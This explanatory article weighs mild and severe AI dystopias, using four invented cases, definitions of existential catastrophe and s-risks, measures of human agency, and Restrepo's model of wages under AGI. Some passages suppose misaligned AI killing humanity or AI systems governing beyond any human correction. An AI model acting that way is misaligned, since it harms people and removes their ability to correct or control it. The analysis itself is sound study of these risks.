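# Mild and severe AI dystopias: how to judge a harmful long-run future and how much attention it deserves

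## What an AI dystopia is and what has to be judged

An AI dystopia is a lasting and widespread state of society, caused largely by AI, that is clearly worse than people could reasonably have hoped for. The word "dystopia" means "bad place", and most readers know it from fiction, such as the police state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or the drugged contentment in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Four imagined futures, Cases A to D, illustrate the range of outcomes at issue but are not forecasts.

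In Case A, machines do most of the work people once did for pay, and do it more cheaply. A former accountant lives on a monthly public payment and earns a little extra by sitting with elderly neighbours. The payment covers rent and food but not much else, and many of the accountant's friends no longer know what they are good for. But the elections are real. When one government cut the payment, people voted it out, and the next parliament reversed the cut.

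Everyone in Case B has what they need. Housing and medicine are free and excellent, people live long lives, and most say they are happy. AI systems run the ministries, the courts and the supply of goods. People can complain about this arrangement, but no vote, lawsuit or strike will ever change it.

In Case C, a regime uses AI to listen to every conversation and punish dissent. Its police and army are machines, so no soldier can refuse to fire and no clerk can deliberately lose a file. Most people suffer so much hunger, forced labour and fear that their lives are worse than no life at all. These conditions continue unchanged from one generation to the next.

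In Case D, AI causes the death of every human being. An AI system might pursue a goal that is incompatible with human survival, or people might use a weapon they built with AI's help.

The cases separate features that usually occur together. People in Case B have a higher standard of living than people in Case A by almost any measure, yet they can no longer change their situation. Everyone dies in Case D, while people in Case C stay alive in conditions so bad that survival is a misfortune. A real future could mix these features or pass from one case to another. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, allows for the same possibilities in its own scenarios. One of the five, "AI-Dystopia", combines mass surveillance, huge job losses, a tiny enriched elite and the disappearance of human subordinates who might refuse an order. It rests on much the same technical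 assumptions as the hopeful scenario, "Futurama", but differs in what people do with the technology.

Aaronson and Barak also point out that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether industrial civilisation is a triumph over poverty or a source of inequality. The definition of an AI dystopia therefore needs a standard of comparison. Case A might be richer than the world of 2026 and still be a dystopia if people could reasonably have hoped for far more from the same machines. Someone who expected less could call it disappointing but tolerable.

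### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. It defines misaligned AI as AI that tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Those intentions may be those of a user, a developer or society as a whole. It matters whose they are, because an AI system perfectly aligned with a dictator could run Case C. A misaligned system also doesn't have to be malevolent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces dangerous behaviour to badly specified goals, unexpected generalisation, harmful users and reckless institutions.

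A catastrophe is an event or process that does very great harm to very many people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk* is slightly wider, covering all "Earth-originating intelligent life". The two ideas differ in permanence. The reference entry *Existential catastrophe* explains that even a worldwide collapse of civilisation counts only as a global catastrophe if people can recover from it. The death toll is therefore a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a disaster could kill an extraordinary number of people and leave survivors who rebuild, while a large and healthy population could permanently lose its influence over the future.

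Case D is an existential catastrophe, and so is Case C if it never ends. Case A is not. Case B is harder to classify because the answer depends on the definition used. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes, and describes the last as a civilisation stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes another passage in which Ord requires that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone, so that "very little remains". A world of long, healthy and mostly happy lives does not obviously meet that test, though it might if one thinks that humanity could otherwise have achieved something vastly better.

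Sienicki and Sienicki put permanent human disempowerment in the third place instead, and say explicitly that it could coexist with material prosperity. Case B is a strong candidate under their definition, though they concede that the classification involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter. The choice of definition matters because someone who says "existential risk comes first" and counts Case B as existential has a much broader programme than someone who says the same thing and means Case D.

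Human agency is people's real ability to form their own judgements and to shape their lives and their society. Bengio and colleagues define its individual and shared sides separately, as human autonomy and collective autonomy. People can lose one and keep the other. People in Case B may choose their hobbies, friends and beliefs quite freely while having no say in how the systems govern them. The accountant in Case A has lost a career but can still vote.

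Writers also disagree about when delegation to machines becomes a loss. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, classes the delegation of key decisions to AI systems as "loss of human agency", along with people losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life. Sienicki and Sienicki think people can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action, as long as suitable institutions let them influence the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. Their test is more useful for long-run questions. People have always handed decisions to doctors, pilots and civil servants, and this was tolerable because they could take the decisions back.

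The last term comes from decision theory. The expected value of a choice or situation is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each p is the probability of one outcome and each v is its value. In an invented example, one bad outcome has a 2% probability and would reduce value by 1,000 units, so its expected loss is 20 units. Another has a 30% probability and would reduce value by 50 units, so its expected loss is 15, less than that of the rarer outcome. But if the likelier outcome would in fact reduce value by 80 units, its expected loss rises to 24, which is the larger of the two. Much of the argument about AI dystopias is over the size of such reductions, which nobody can look up.

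### Where AI stands in late 2026

Long-run outcomes are a current concern because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures this ability with a "50% time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the same problem in more detail. The test set contained only 19 software tasks that would take people longer than eight hours, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

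METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The gains are uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

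That unevenness limits what we can infer about Case A. METR cautions that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since METR's test tasks come mostly from software and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and messier goals.

AI is also doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress would plateau, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically through 2030, and said that acceleration could come, for example, from AI speeding up AI research. In November, Newsroom America reported a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that continues, changes that societies once had decades to absorb could arrive within a few years, and some choices about who controls the systems may be hard to change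 later.

### The dispute

Some people hold that only extinction, and outcomes equally final, should guide long-run priorities. Bostrom (2013) gives the main reason in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, arguing that existential risks threaten the entire future, so on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in them has enormous expected value. Bostrom therefore proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Others reply that outcomes in the middle of the range are likelier, more lasting or more harmful than this view assumes. They point especially to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. A researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to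 stop* calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Aaronson and Barak offer a more practical argument for looking beyond extinction. They suggest that if the assumptions behind sudden extinction are correct, anything short of draconian regulation might be futile, so one might concentrate on the other scenarios for methodological reasons alone.

Loose vocabulary makes the dispute worse. *Levels of Doom* complains that "doom" can mean extinction or disempowerment, and people switch between the two meanings. When someone argues that AI will kill everybody, an opponent may answer that AI systems would probably care just enough about people to keep them around, and think this settles the matter, although much of the original argument may still show that people would lose control. Warnings about disempowerment can also be misunderstood, because many people already feel powerless and live good lives,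 so the warning sounds to them like a description of ordinary life. Naming the exact outcome removes this confusion and leaves the real disagreements, such as how bad Case B is and whether anything like Case A would stay as it is.

### The judgements, in order

Officials, funders, researchers and voters face these questions, usually before the evidence is in. An official who drafts a law on public payments has to guess whether a society could comfortably remain in Case A. A foundation with a fixed budget chooses between research on misaligned AI and research on labour markets, and a young researcher may commit to one of them for a decade. Voters decide what governments may hand over to machines. Bengio and colleagues call the official's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society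 exposed.

Six judgements are involved. The order matters because each one needs the answers before it.

1. Place the outcome on a scale from mild to severe. This means asking how bad life is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether people can undo it; Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks in a similar spirit, by scope and intensity. The name of a risk does not settle its place. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, has "inequality & unemployment" among its categories, and those words fit a bad decade for office workers as well as they fit Case A. At this stage the duration is only part of the description of an imagined future. Whether a real society would stay there is a separate matter.

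2. Trace its cause. Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, distinguishes catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, a concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser failures add up. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess. It is one informed person's guess, but it is a useful warning against looking for a single culprit.

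3. Test whether it lasts. A society may correct a harm, live with it or let it grow. Evidence that people have lost influence is not yet evidence that they have lost it for good, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that even a long failure to recover does not prove permanence. One has to explain why the ways back would stay closed. Case B stipulates that they do. A forecaster who predicts something like Case B has to show it.

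4. Estimate its probability. Here it is easy to leave out a whole branch. Sienicki and Sienicki write E for a permanent existential outcome and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe on the way to it, and split the total probability in two:

   P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term covers futures in which people permanently lose control without any disaster. Anyone who counts only disasters assumes, perhaps without noticing, that this term is zero.

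5. Compare its value with that of the alternatives, including extinction. Facts alone cannot do this. Two people could agree on every detail of Case B and still disagree about whether it is a minor disappointment or the loss of nearly everything worth having. Barak takes a clear position: a future under the control of AI or of a small unelected group is not a good one, even if people are materially well off.

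6. Divide attention and choose measures. The largest expected loss does not automatically deserve the most effort, since some problems yield to effort more readily than others. Measures can also work against each other. Barak gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties, which may reduce the danger of misuse while concentrating power in fewer hands. A policy against Case D could in this way make Case B or Case C more likely.

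## Placing an outcome on a scale from mild to severe

A future is good or bad only in comparison with something else, so scoring one requires a baseline. As an invented illustration, suppose we rate how well a society's people live from 0 to 100, and give the world of 2026 a 50 and Case A a 55. Without advanced AI, ordinary growth and better medicine would probably have raised the score to 60 by the time of Case A. The best feasible society with the same machines, one that shared their output well and left people with something worthwhile to do, would reach 90.

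Case A is a modest improvement on 2026, a small loss compared with the likely future without AI, and what looks like an enormous loss compared with the best feasible society, which scores 35 points higher. All three verdicts are correct. The first comparison shows whether life has improved, the second shows how AI affected it, and the third shows how much people have wasted.

The definition of an AI dystopia measures an outcome against what people could reasonably have hoped for. This is a lower standard than the best feasible society, which hardly any society would reach because it takes luck as well as good choices. If a sensible person in 2026, weighing the good outcomes against the bad, would have hoped for 75, then Case A is 20 points short and counts as a fairly mild dystopia. If that person would have hoped for only 58, Case A barely counts as one.

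Almost any future can count as a dystopia if it is compared with a high enough baseline. Classical utilitarians judge a world by its total happiness minus its total suffering. According to an entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, this theory might count a world as a dystopia even if everyone in it lived permanently like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because people could have attained much more. Many readers will find that absurd. They agree that the people in such a world live well, but they reject the baseline.

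### Five questions

Once the baseline is fixed, an outcome's place on the scale depends on how many people it affects, how bad their daily life is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it.

Lists of AI risks seldom answer them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from existing frameworks into 24 groups; by March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Two of the groups are close to Cases A and B. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered or become weaker thinkers. "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers AI that creates value by reproducing human creativity, which destabilises economic and social systems that depend on human effort. People might also come to value human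 skill less, and culture might become more uniform.

The agency group ranges from people who let an AI system decide what they eat to organisations that hand over control to stay competitive, so it includes both nuisances and possible disasters. Slattery and colleagues found that 34% of the documents mention loss of agency and 32% mention devaluation of effort, compared with 63% for unfair discrimination, but they acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. The 2026 study of 272 experts has since applied a severity rubric to a similar list. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), 668 of 684 US federal texts on AI governance do not cover devaluation of effort, and the other 16 cover it only minimally. These counts measure attention rather than severity, so a neglected harm could still be a small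 one.

Duration and reversibility are easy to confuse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse of civilisation could last for centuries while recovery remained possible throughout. People living through a harm also cannot be certain that it is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that seems very likely to be permanent. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future, that person cannot yet be sure that one has happened, because the dictatorship might turn out to be short. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on expected value, under which the takeover counts immediately if it lowers the expected value of the future far enough.

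None of the five questions is about how capable the machines are, and the two middle worlds in Aaronson and Barak's essay show why capability would be a poor guide to severity. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have similar technology and could easily score the same for the number of people affected and for duration. They differ in who bears the harm and in daily life, since people in Futurama use AI to reduce poverty and widen access to food, healthcare and education. They also differ in reversibility, because people can get rid of a bad government by refusing or subverting orders, and in AI-Dystopia they lose that ability. Aaronson and Barak therefore want regulation in Futurama to focus more on spreading AI development widely than on restricting it, with antitrust and open-science rules to keep Futurama from becoming AI-Dystopia.

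### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would fare. Probability was a third dimension, which he left off the grid. His examples were these:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
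| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or irreversibly cripples them, leaving them far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Life imprisonment is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. Although Bostrom calls a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade extremely horrible, he classes it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. The grid thus combines how bad life is with whether people can recover, while the five questions treat these separately.

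Case A is a global endurable harm on this grid. Case D is terminal, and so is Case C if it never ends. Case B depends on whether its people have lost the life they aspire to. For a citizen who wanted to help govern the country, the loss is something like life imprisonment in comfortable conditions, but a neighbour who never cared for politics might not feel confined at all.

Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four classes. Two of the definitions use "posthumanity", roughly a stage at which technology has raised people's powers far above their present level.

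- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
- Crunches: human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it achieves only a small share of the desirable things that were within reach.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably develops in a direction that leaves little or nothing of what people value.

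Case D is a bang if it happens quickly. Bostrom gives *Brave New World* as an example of a crunch, since a world government with advanced surveillance or mind control might put down every insurrection and permanently hold humanity at one level of development. Case B is also a crunch if its AI systems stop further development. Case C fits one of his examples of a shriek, a repressive world regime, but it would be a crunch if the regime kept its subjects at today's level of technology. He admits that people can't fully decide which futures are shrieks until they know what is desirable.

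Bostrom revised both schemes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He extended scope beyond "global" to harms that affect many generations and to "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, with "hellish" in brackets as a possible further step. A crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life, and an existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

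The new classes use technological maturity in place of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible. The first class is human extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In "flawed realisation", it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

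The two parts of this revision fit together poorly in Case B, because the classes are about what humanity could have become and the severity grades are mostly about how people live. The case looks like permanent stagnation if technology stops, or flawed realisation if technology matures and people never put it to much good use. Yet its people live long and comfortable lives, so the harm is pan-generational without obviously being crushing. MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, similarly notes that some forms of stagnation and flawed realisation could arrive with no rapid wave of deaths and no economic damage, and would then be existential catastrophes without being global catastrophes in the usual sense.

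### Who wants the dystopia

Ord sorts lasting dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. An enforced dystopia, such as Case C, is one that some people want and impose on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and the EA Forum entry suggests North Korea as a real, local one. Ord spoke of a totalitarian "world in chains" in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books.

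An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. It can exist because what is rational for each person may be bad for all of them. In an example the entry borrows from the writer Scott Alexander, a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Each citizen hates the rules but obeys them, because the others would kill anyone who stopped. Competition between companies or countries could work similarly if each handed decisions to AI for fear that the others would do so first.

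Most people in a desired dystopia are content with it. MichaelA quotes Ord's examples: a world that never recognises some important form of injustice, one that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and one whose people replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. The entry also describes Bostrom's version of the last example, in which people outsource more and more to digital minds until an advanced and complex civilisation remains but nobody in it is conscious. Its members might still insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living.

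Case B could be a desired dystopia, since most of its people say they are happy. Their approval is therefore weak evidence about where it belongs on the scale, because people in a society that had lost sight of its own mistakes would also approve of it. A serious objection is that outsiders who call a contented society a dystopia are putting their own values above those of the people who live there, and the outsiders may be the ones who are wrong. The dispute also depends on moral theory. If all that matters is the absence of suffering, Bostrom's civilisation without consciousness isn't a catastrophe.

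### Worse than extinction

The scale must extend below extinction to include Case C, in which people live lives worse than no life. Those lives would rate below zero on the illustrative scale, so each new generation makes the total worse, while after extinction (Case D) there are no more human lives to add. Anyone who judges a future by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives must therefore rank an endless Case C below Case D, and many people who reject that method would rank them the same way.

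The extreme end of the scale consists of suffering risks, or s-risks. The original definition, from a 2017 talk by the researcher Max Daniel, concerned suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth until then. MichaelA records that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that focuses on s-risks, later changed this to suffering that is significant relative to the amount one expects in the future. Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, explained that it made the change because the older wording could cover a galaxy-wide utopia whose people still had occasional headaches, and seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent that utopia.

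Suffering catastrophes and existential catastrophes overlap but are not the same. An endless world tyranny could easily be both. But if a universe were one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might say that humanity had fulfilled its potential, which would make it a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one. The sufferers also need not be human. MichaelA mentions wild animals and digital minds whose pain a contented society fails to notice. If Case B relied on such minds, its score would fall a long way even if its citizens' experiences stayed the same.

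Case D could be revised in a similar way. Greaves argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent, sentient and live well. But an AI system that had killed everyone might go on to run huge numbers of simulations containing beings that suffer. "Everyone dies" therefore describes the outcome for the people who die but leaves out what happens afterwards, which also affects how severe the outcome is.

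### Agency now and agency for good

Sienicki and Sienicki separate two quantities that people often merge when they say that humanity is "losing control". The first, written H_agency(t), is the influence people have at time t. It runs from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong and effective influence. The scale has a direction but no calibration, and it contains no threshold below which people count as disempowered. The second is a probability:

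Q_agency = P(people avoid a permanent loss of agency | F)

Here F is a specified hazardous process involving AI, such as transferring courts and ministries to AI systems over twenty years. The chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency.

H_agency and Q_agency can differ widely, as in these two invented countries. The first has handed its government to AI systems for a two-year emergency, under a law that its army, courts and voters can all enforce. Its H_agency is 0.2 and its Q_agency is 0.95. In the second, citizens still win votes and change policies, but the state is closing every office that could run the country without its AI systems. Its H_agency is 0.7 and its Q_agency is 0.4. The people of the first country would seem worse off to a visitor, but they have a 5% chance of losing their influence for good, compared with 60% in the second.

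We can't infer from a low H_agency that a loss is permanent, or from a low Q_agency that it has already happened. Q_agency is an estimate for people who don't yet know the outcome, so there is nothing for it to estimate in Case B, which stipulates that influence over government is gone and will not return. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a society's biological survival, civilisational capacity and agency separately, and choose not to combine them into a single severity score. Case B does very well on survival and capacity but has almost no collective agency.

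### The four cases

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Most people who would have lived by their work | Everyone | Nearly everyone outside the regime | Everyone |
| How bad is daily life? | Secure but tight, and many feel useless | Comfortable, long and mostly happy | For most, worse than no life | Nobody is left to live it |
| How long does it last? | As long as voters leave it in place | For ever | Generation after generation | For ever |
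| Can people undo it? | Yes, through elections and laws | No | Nobody under the regime has the means | No |
| Who bears it? | Former workers more than owners of machines | Everyone, including those born too late to have had a say | The population, while the rulers gain | All living people and, on many views, those who would have lived |
| Place on the scale | Mild to moderate | Mild to live in, severe overall | The most severe of the four | Severe, though less so than Case C |

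A comfortable life and a permanent loss can go together, which is why Case B gets two descriptions in the last row. A rough formula shows how a small daily loss can become a large one:

total loss = number of people × loss per person per year × years

Two hypothetical cases, A and B, each affect 8 billion people at any time. In Case A, each person's life falls 20 points a year short of what they could reasonably have hoped for, until voters fix the problem after 40 years. The total loss is 6.4 trillion points. In Case B, people have every comfort but no say in how the systems govern them, so their lives rate 70 instead of the 75 they could have hoped for. The loss is only 5 points per person per year, but it lasts 10,000 years, so the total is 400 trillion points, more than sixty times that of Case A.

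The best argument against calling Case B severe comes from the same formula. If life there rates 80 instead of 70, the 5-point loss becomes a 5-point gain, and permanence multiplies the gain just as it multiplied the loss. Someone who trusts the AI systems to govern better than people would, and to keep doing so, should welcome an arrangement that nobody can overturn. The reply is that people couldn't fix mistakes they discovered later. Every past society accepted some practice that its descendants came to see as a terrible wrong, and Case B would preserve such a practice along with everything else. How severe Case B is therefore depends heavily on how likely its founders were to get things right the first time.

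An outcome's place on the scale also depends on the baseline. Greaves considers a definition of existential catastrophe that covers any event nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Suppose extinction rates 0 and Case B rates 70. Someone who thinks people could have hoped for 75 will say that Case B loses about 7% of what extinction would, which is far too little to meet the definition. A utilitarian who thinks a future worth 10,000 was within reach will say it loses over 99%, even if the two agree completely about the lives in Case B.

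### Common mistakes

A gradual change can be severe, though people often treat "gradual" as though it meant "mild". The speed of a change affects how soon people notice it and how well they can prepare, but it doesn't limit how far the change goes. Bostrom's whimpers are slow by definition and end with the loss of almost everything people value. He adds that near-term choices may decide whether humanity sets off on such a path, and that stopping later may be difficult or impossible. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, a slow loss could escape notice because each decision to delegate may be reasonable, even though together the decisions weaken the institutions through which people could object.

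People may also survive a disaster without ever recovering from it. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which people live on in small numbers at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Ord, in the same interview, imagined a collapse that ruined the environment and left humanity as foragers for ever. The reverse mistake is to assume that people can eventually put right whatever they survive. A decade under Bostrom's Reich would not be a minor matter even if life improved in the eleventh year.

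An average can also hide how badly some people fare. Bostrom notes that such a Reich, though endurable for humanity, could be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted. Even H_agency doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a moderate figure could describe a society of equals or one in which a small group makes every important decision. Suppose that 95% of people live at 80 on the illustrative scale and 5% at −50, far below the point at which life is worth having. The average is 73.5, slightly higher than in a society where everyone lives at 73. In a population of 8 billion, 400 million people would live in something like Case C.

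## How human work could lose its economic value

The accountant in Case A lost a career because machines could do the same work more cheaply. Economists usually study such losses by breaking jobs into tasks. An accountant enters invoices, checks them against the tax rules, decides which irregularities to check further and explains the result to the client. Software may take over entering the invoices while the accountant still talks to the client, so a job can shrink or change long before it disappears.

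*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises the best-known version of this task model, developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Automation displaces people from tasks, which lowers demand for their labour. It also raises productivity, so the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do. Finally, it creates new tasks. Whether wages rise or fall depends on the balance of these effects.

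If an accounting firm with 100 staff buys software that halves the hours spent on each client, it needs only 50 people to serve the same number of clients. If lower fees then double the number of clients, it needs all 100 again. If it also hires 20 people to check other companies' AI systems, it ends up with 120. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is over how much demand will grow and who will do the new work.

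One number describes how readily firms swap people for machines when machines become relatively cheaper. It is called the elasticity of substitution and written σ:

σ = (% rise in machine work relative to human work) ÷ (% fall in the price of machine work relative to human work)

Suppose machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work. If σ is 0.5, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to human work, so their spending on machines falls relative to wages and workers' share of income rises. If σ is 2, firms use about 20% more, so spending on machines rises relative to wages and workers' share falls. In *The Future of Work and Capital*, Stiefenhofer (2025) therefore treats AI and human labour as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. If σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and firms buy whichever costs less.

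Workers can earn more even as their share of national income falls. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' share drops from 60% to 40%, their total earnings rise from 60 to 80.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where this process ends if machines can eventually do everything. The model starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

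work done = human labour + computing ÷ α

α is the amount of computing power needed to replicate one unit of human work, such as an hour. It varies by task and is infinite for work that no machine can do. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for all work, and assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

These premises cover physical work, assuming computers can control the machinery it requires. They also cover work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that many patients would insist on a person instead. Such a system might need a great deal of computing, which would make α high but still finite. Automating a task may therefore be possible but not worth the cost.

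The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Unless it expands, growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. Supplementary work, which some economists call accessory work, can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows. Crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary.

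Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing keeps growing. If people alone maintained power stations, for example, maintenance would stay fixed as everything else expanded, and would hold back the whole economy. It would soon be worth using computing for maintenance, however much it took. Machines would therefore do some of this work even if people were relatively better at it, although many people take the principle of comparative advantage to mean that humans and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best.

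If all work is bottleneck work, the long-run result is short enough to write down:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the total amount of computing. H is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's labour, with each person doing the most computationally demanding work they can. A is the output that one unit of computing produces. Total wages are A × H, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is H ÷ (Q + H). With A set at 1 and H at 100, the arithmetic runs as follows:

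| Computing (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows fifty-fold from the top row to the bottom, but wages stay the same. Supplementary work doesn't raise wages, even if people continue to do all of it, because firms would automate it if pay rose above the cost of the computing that could replace the workers.

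The labour share might take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. This comparison may overstate how long the fall would take, since a machine need not imitate a whole brain to do someone's job. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make human labour a negligible part of the total at either estimate of the brain's capacity.

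Flat wages are also less certain than a vanishing labour share. In an extension of the model, AI does scientific research too, and better technology makes all production more efficient. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. The same equations imply that the wages of people in production rise by 10% a year, because better technology makes their hours more productive, while their share of income still shrinks towards zero.

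### An hour of work for two dollars

Suppose a translator charges 30 dollars an hour, and a publisher can get the same work done by computer for 2 dollars. Translators who want to keep the work will find few buyers until they lower their rate to close to 2 dollars. Some clients will pay extra for a human signature on a contract, but they are buying something besides translation. If computing becomes cheaper and the cost drops to 1 dollar, the most that translators can charge for translation alone drops too.

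Wages also have something of a floor. If translators charged only 50 cents, firms would hire them to free up computing worth 2 dollars for other uses. This is why Restrepo says that AGI changes how the economy values human skill without making it worthless. A translator who can also do work that costs 25 dollars an hour to replicate could earn up to 25 dollars an hour, at least until that work gets cheaper to replicate too.

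Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. In the proof's thought experiment, a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they produce just what they did before. In a competitive economy that arranges production efficiently, the move could not raise total output, so the group must contribute, and earn, at least as much outside the zone as inside it.

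The theorem concerns workers as a group, so the translator could still lose badly. It also concerns real wages, meaning what pay can buy. If AI made everything 95% cheaper, 2 dollars would buy what 40 dollars used to. But housing needs land, and more computing power can't create more land in the middle of a city. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails when the economy depends on other scarce resources, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, though AI might also help expand the supply of those resources.

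How quickly wages change depends on what limits automation. When computing is scarce, firms automate a task only once they have enough computing to spare, and workers move gradually to other tasks. When computing is plentiful but no algorithm exists for a task, the task can be automated as soon as someone finds one. Until then, people who do work that machines cannot may earn a large premium because they are scarce. They lose that premium once machines can do all of their tasks, so a high wage in an occupation is poor evidence that the occupation is safe from automation.

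### Objections to the model

In a *Discussion* of the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt the conclusion that workers would gain. The chapter's proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. They point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also question whether workers would still receive the value of what they produce, as the model assumes, if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

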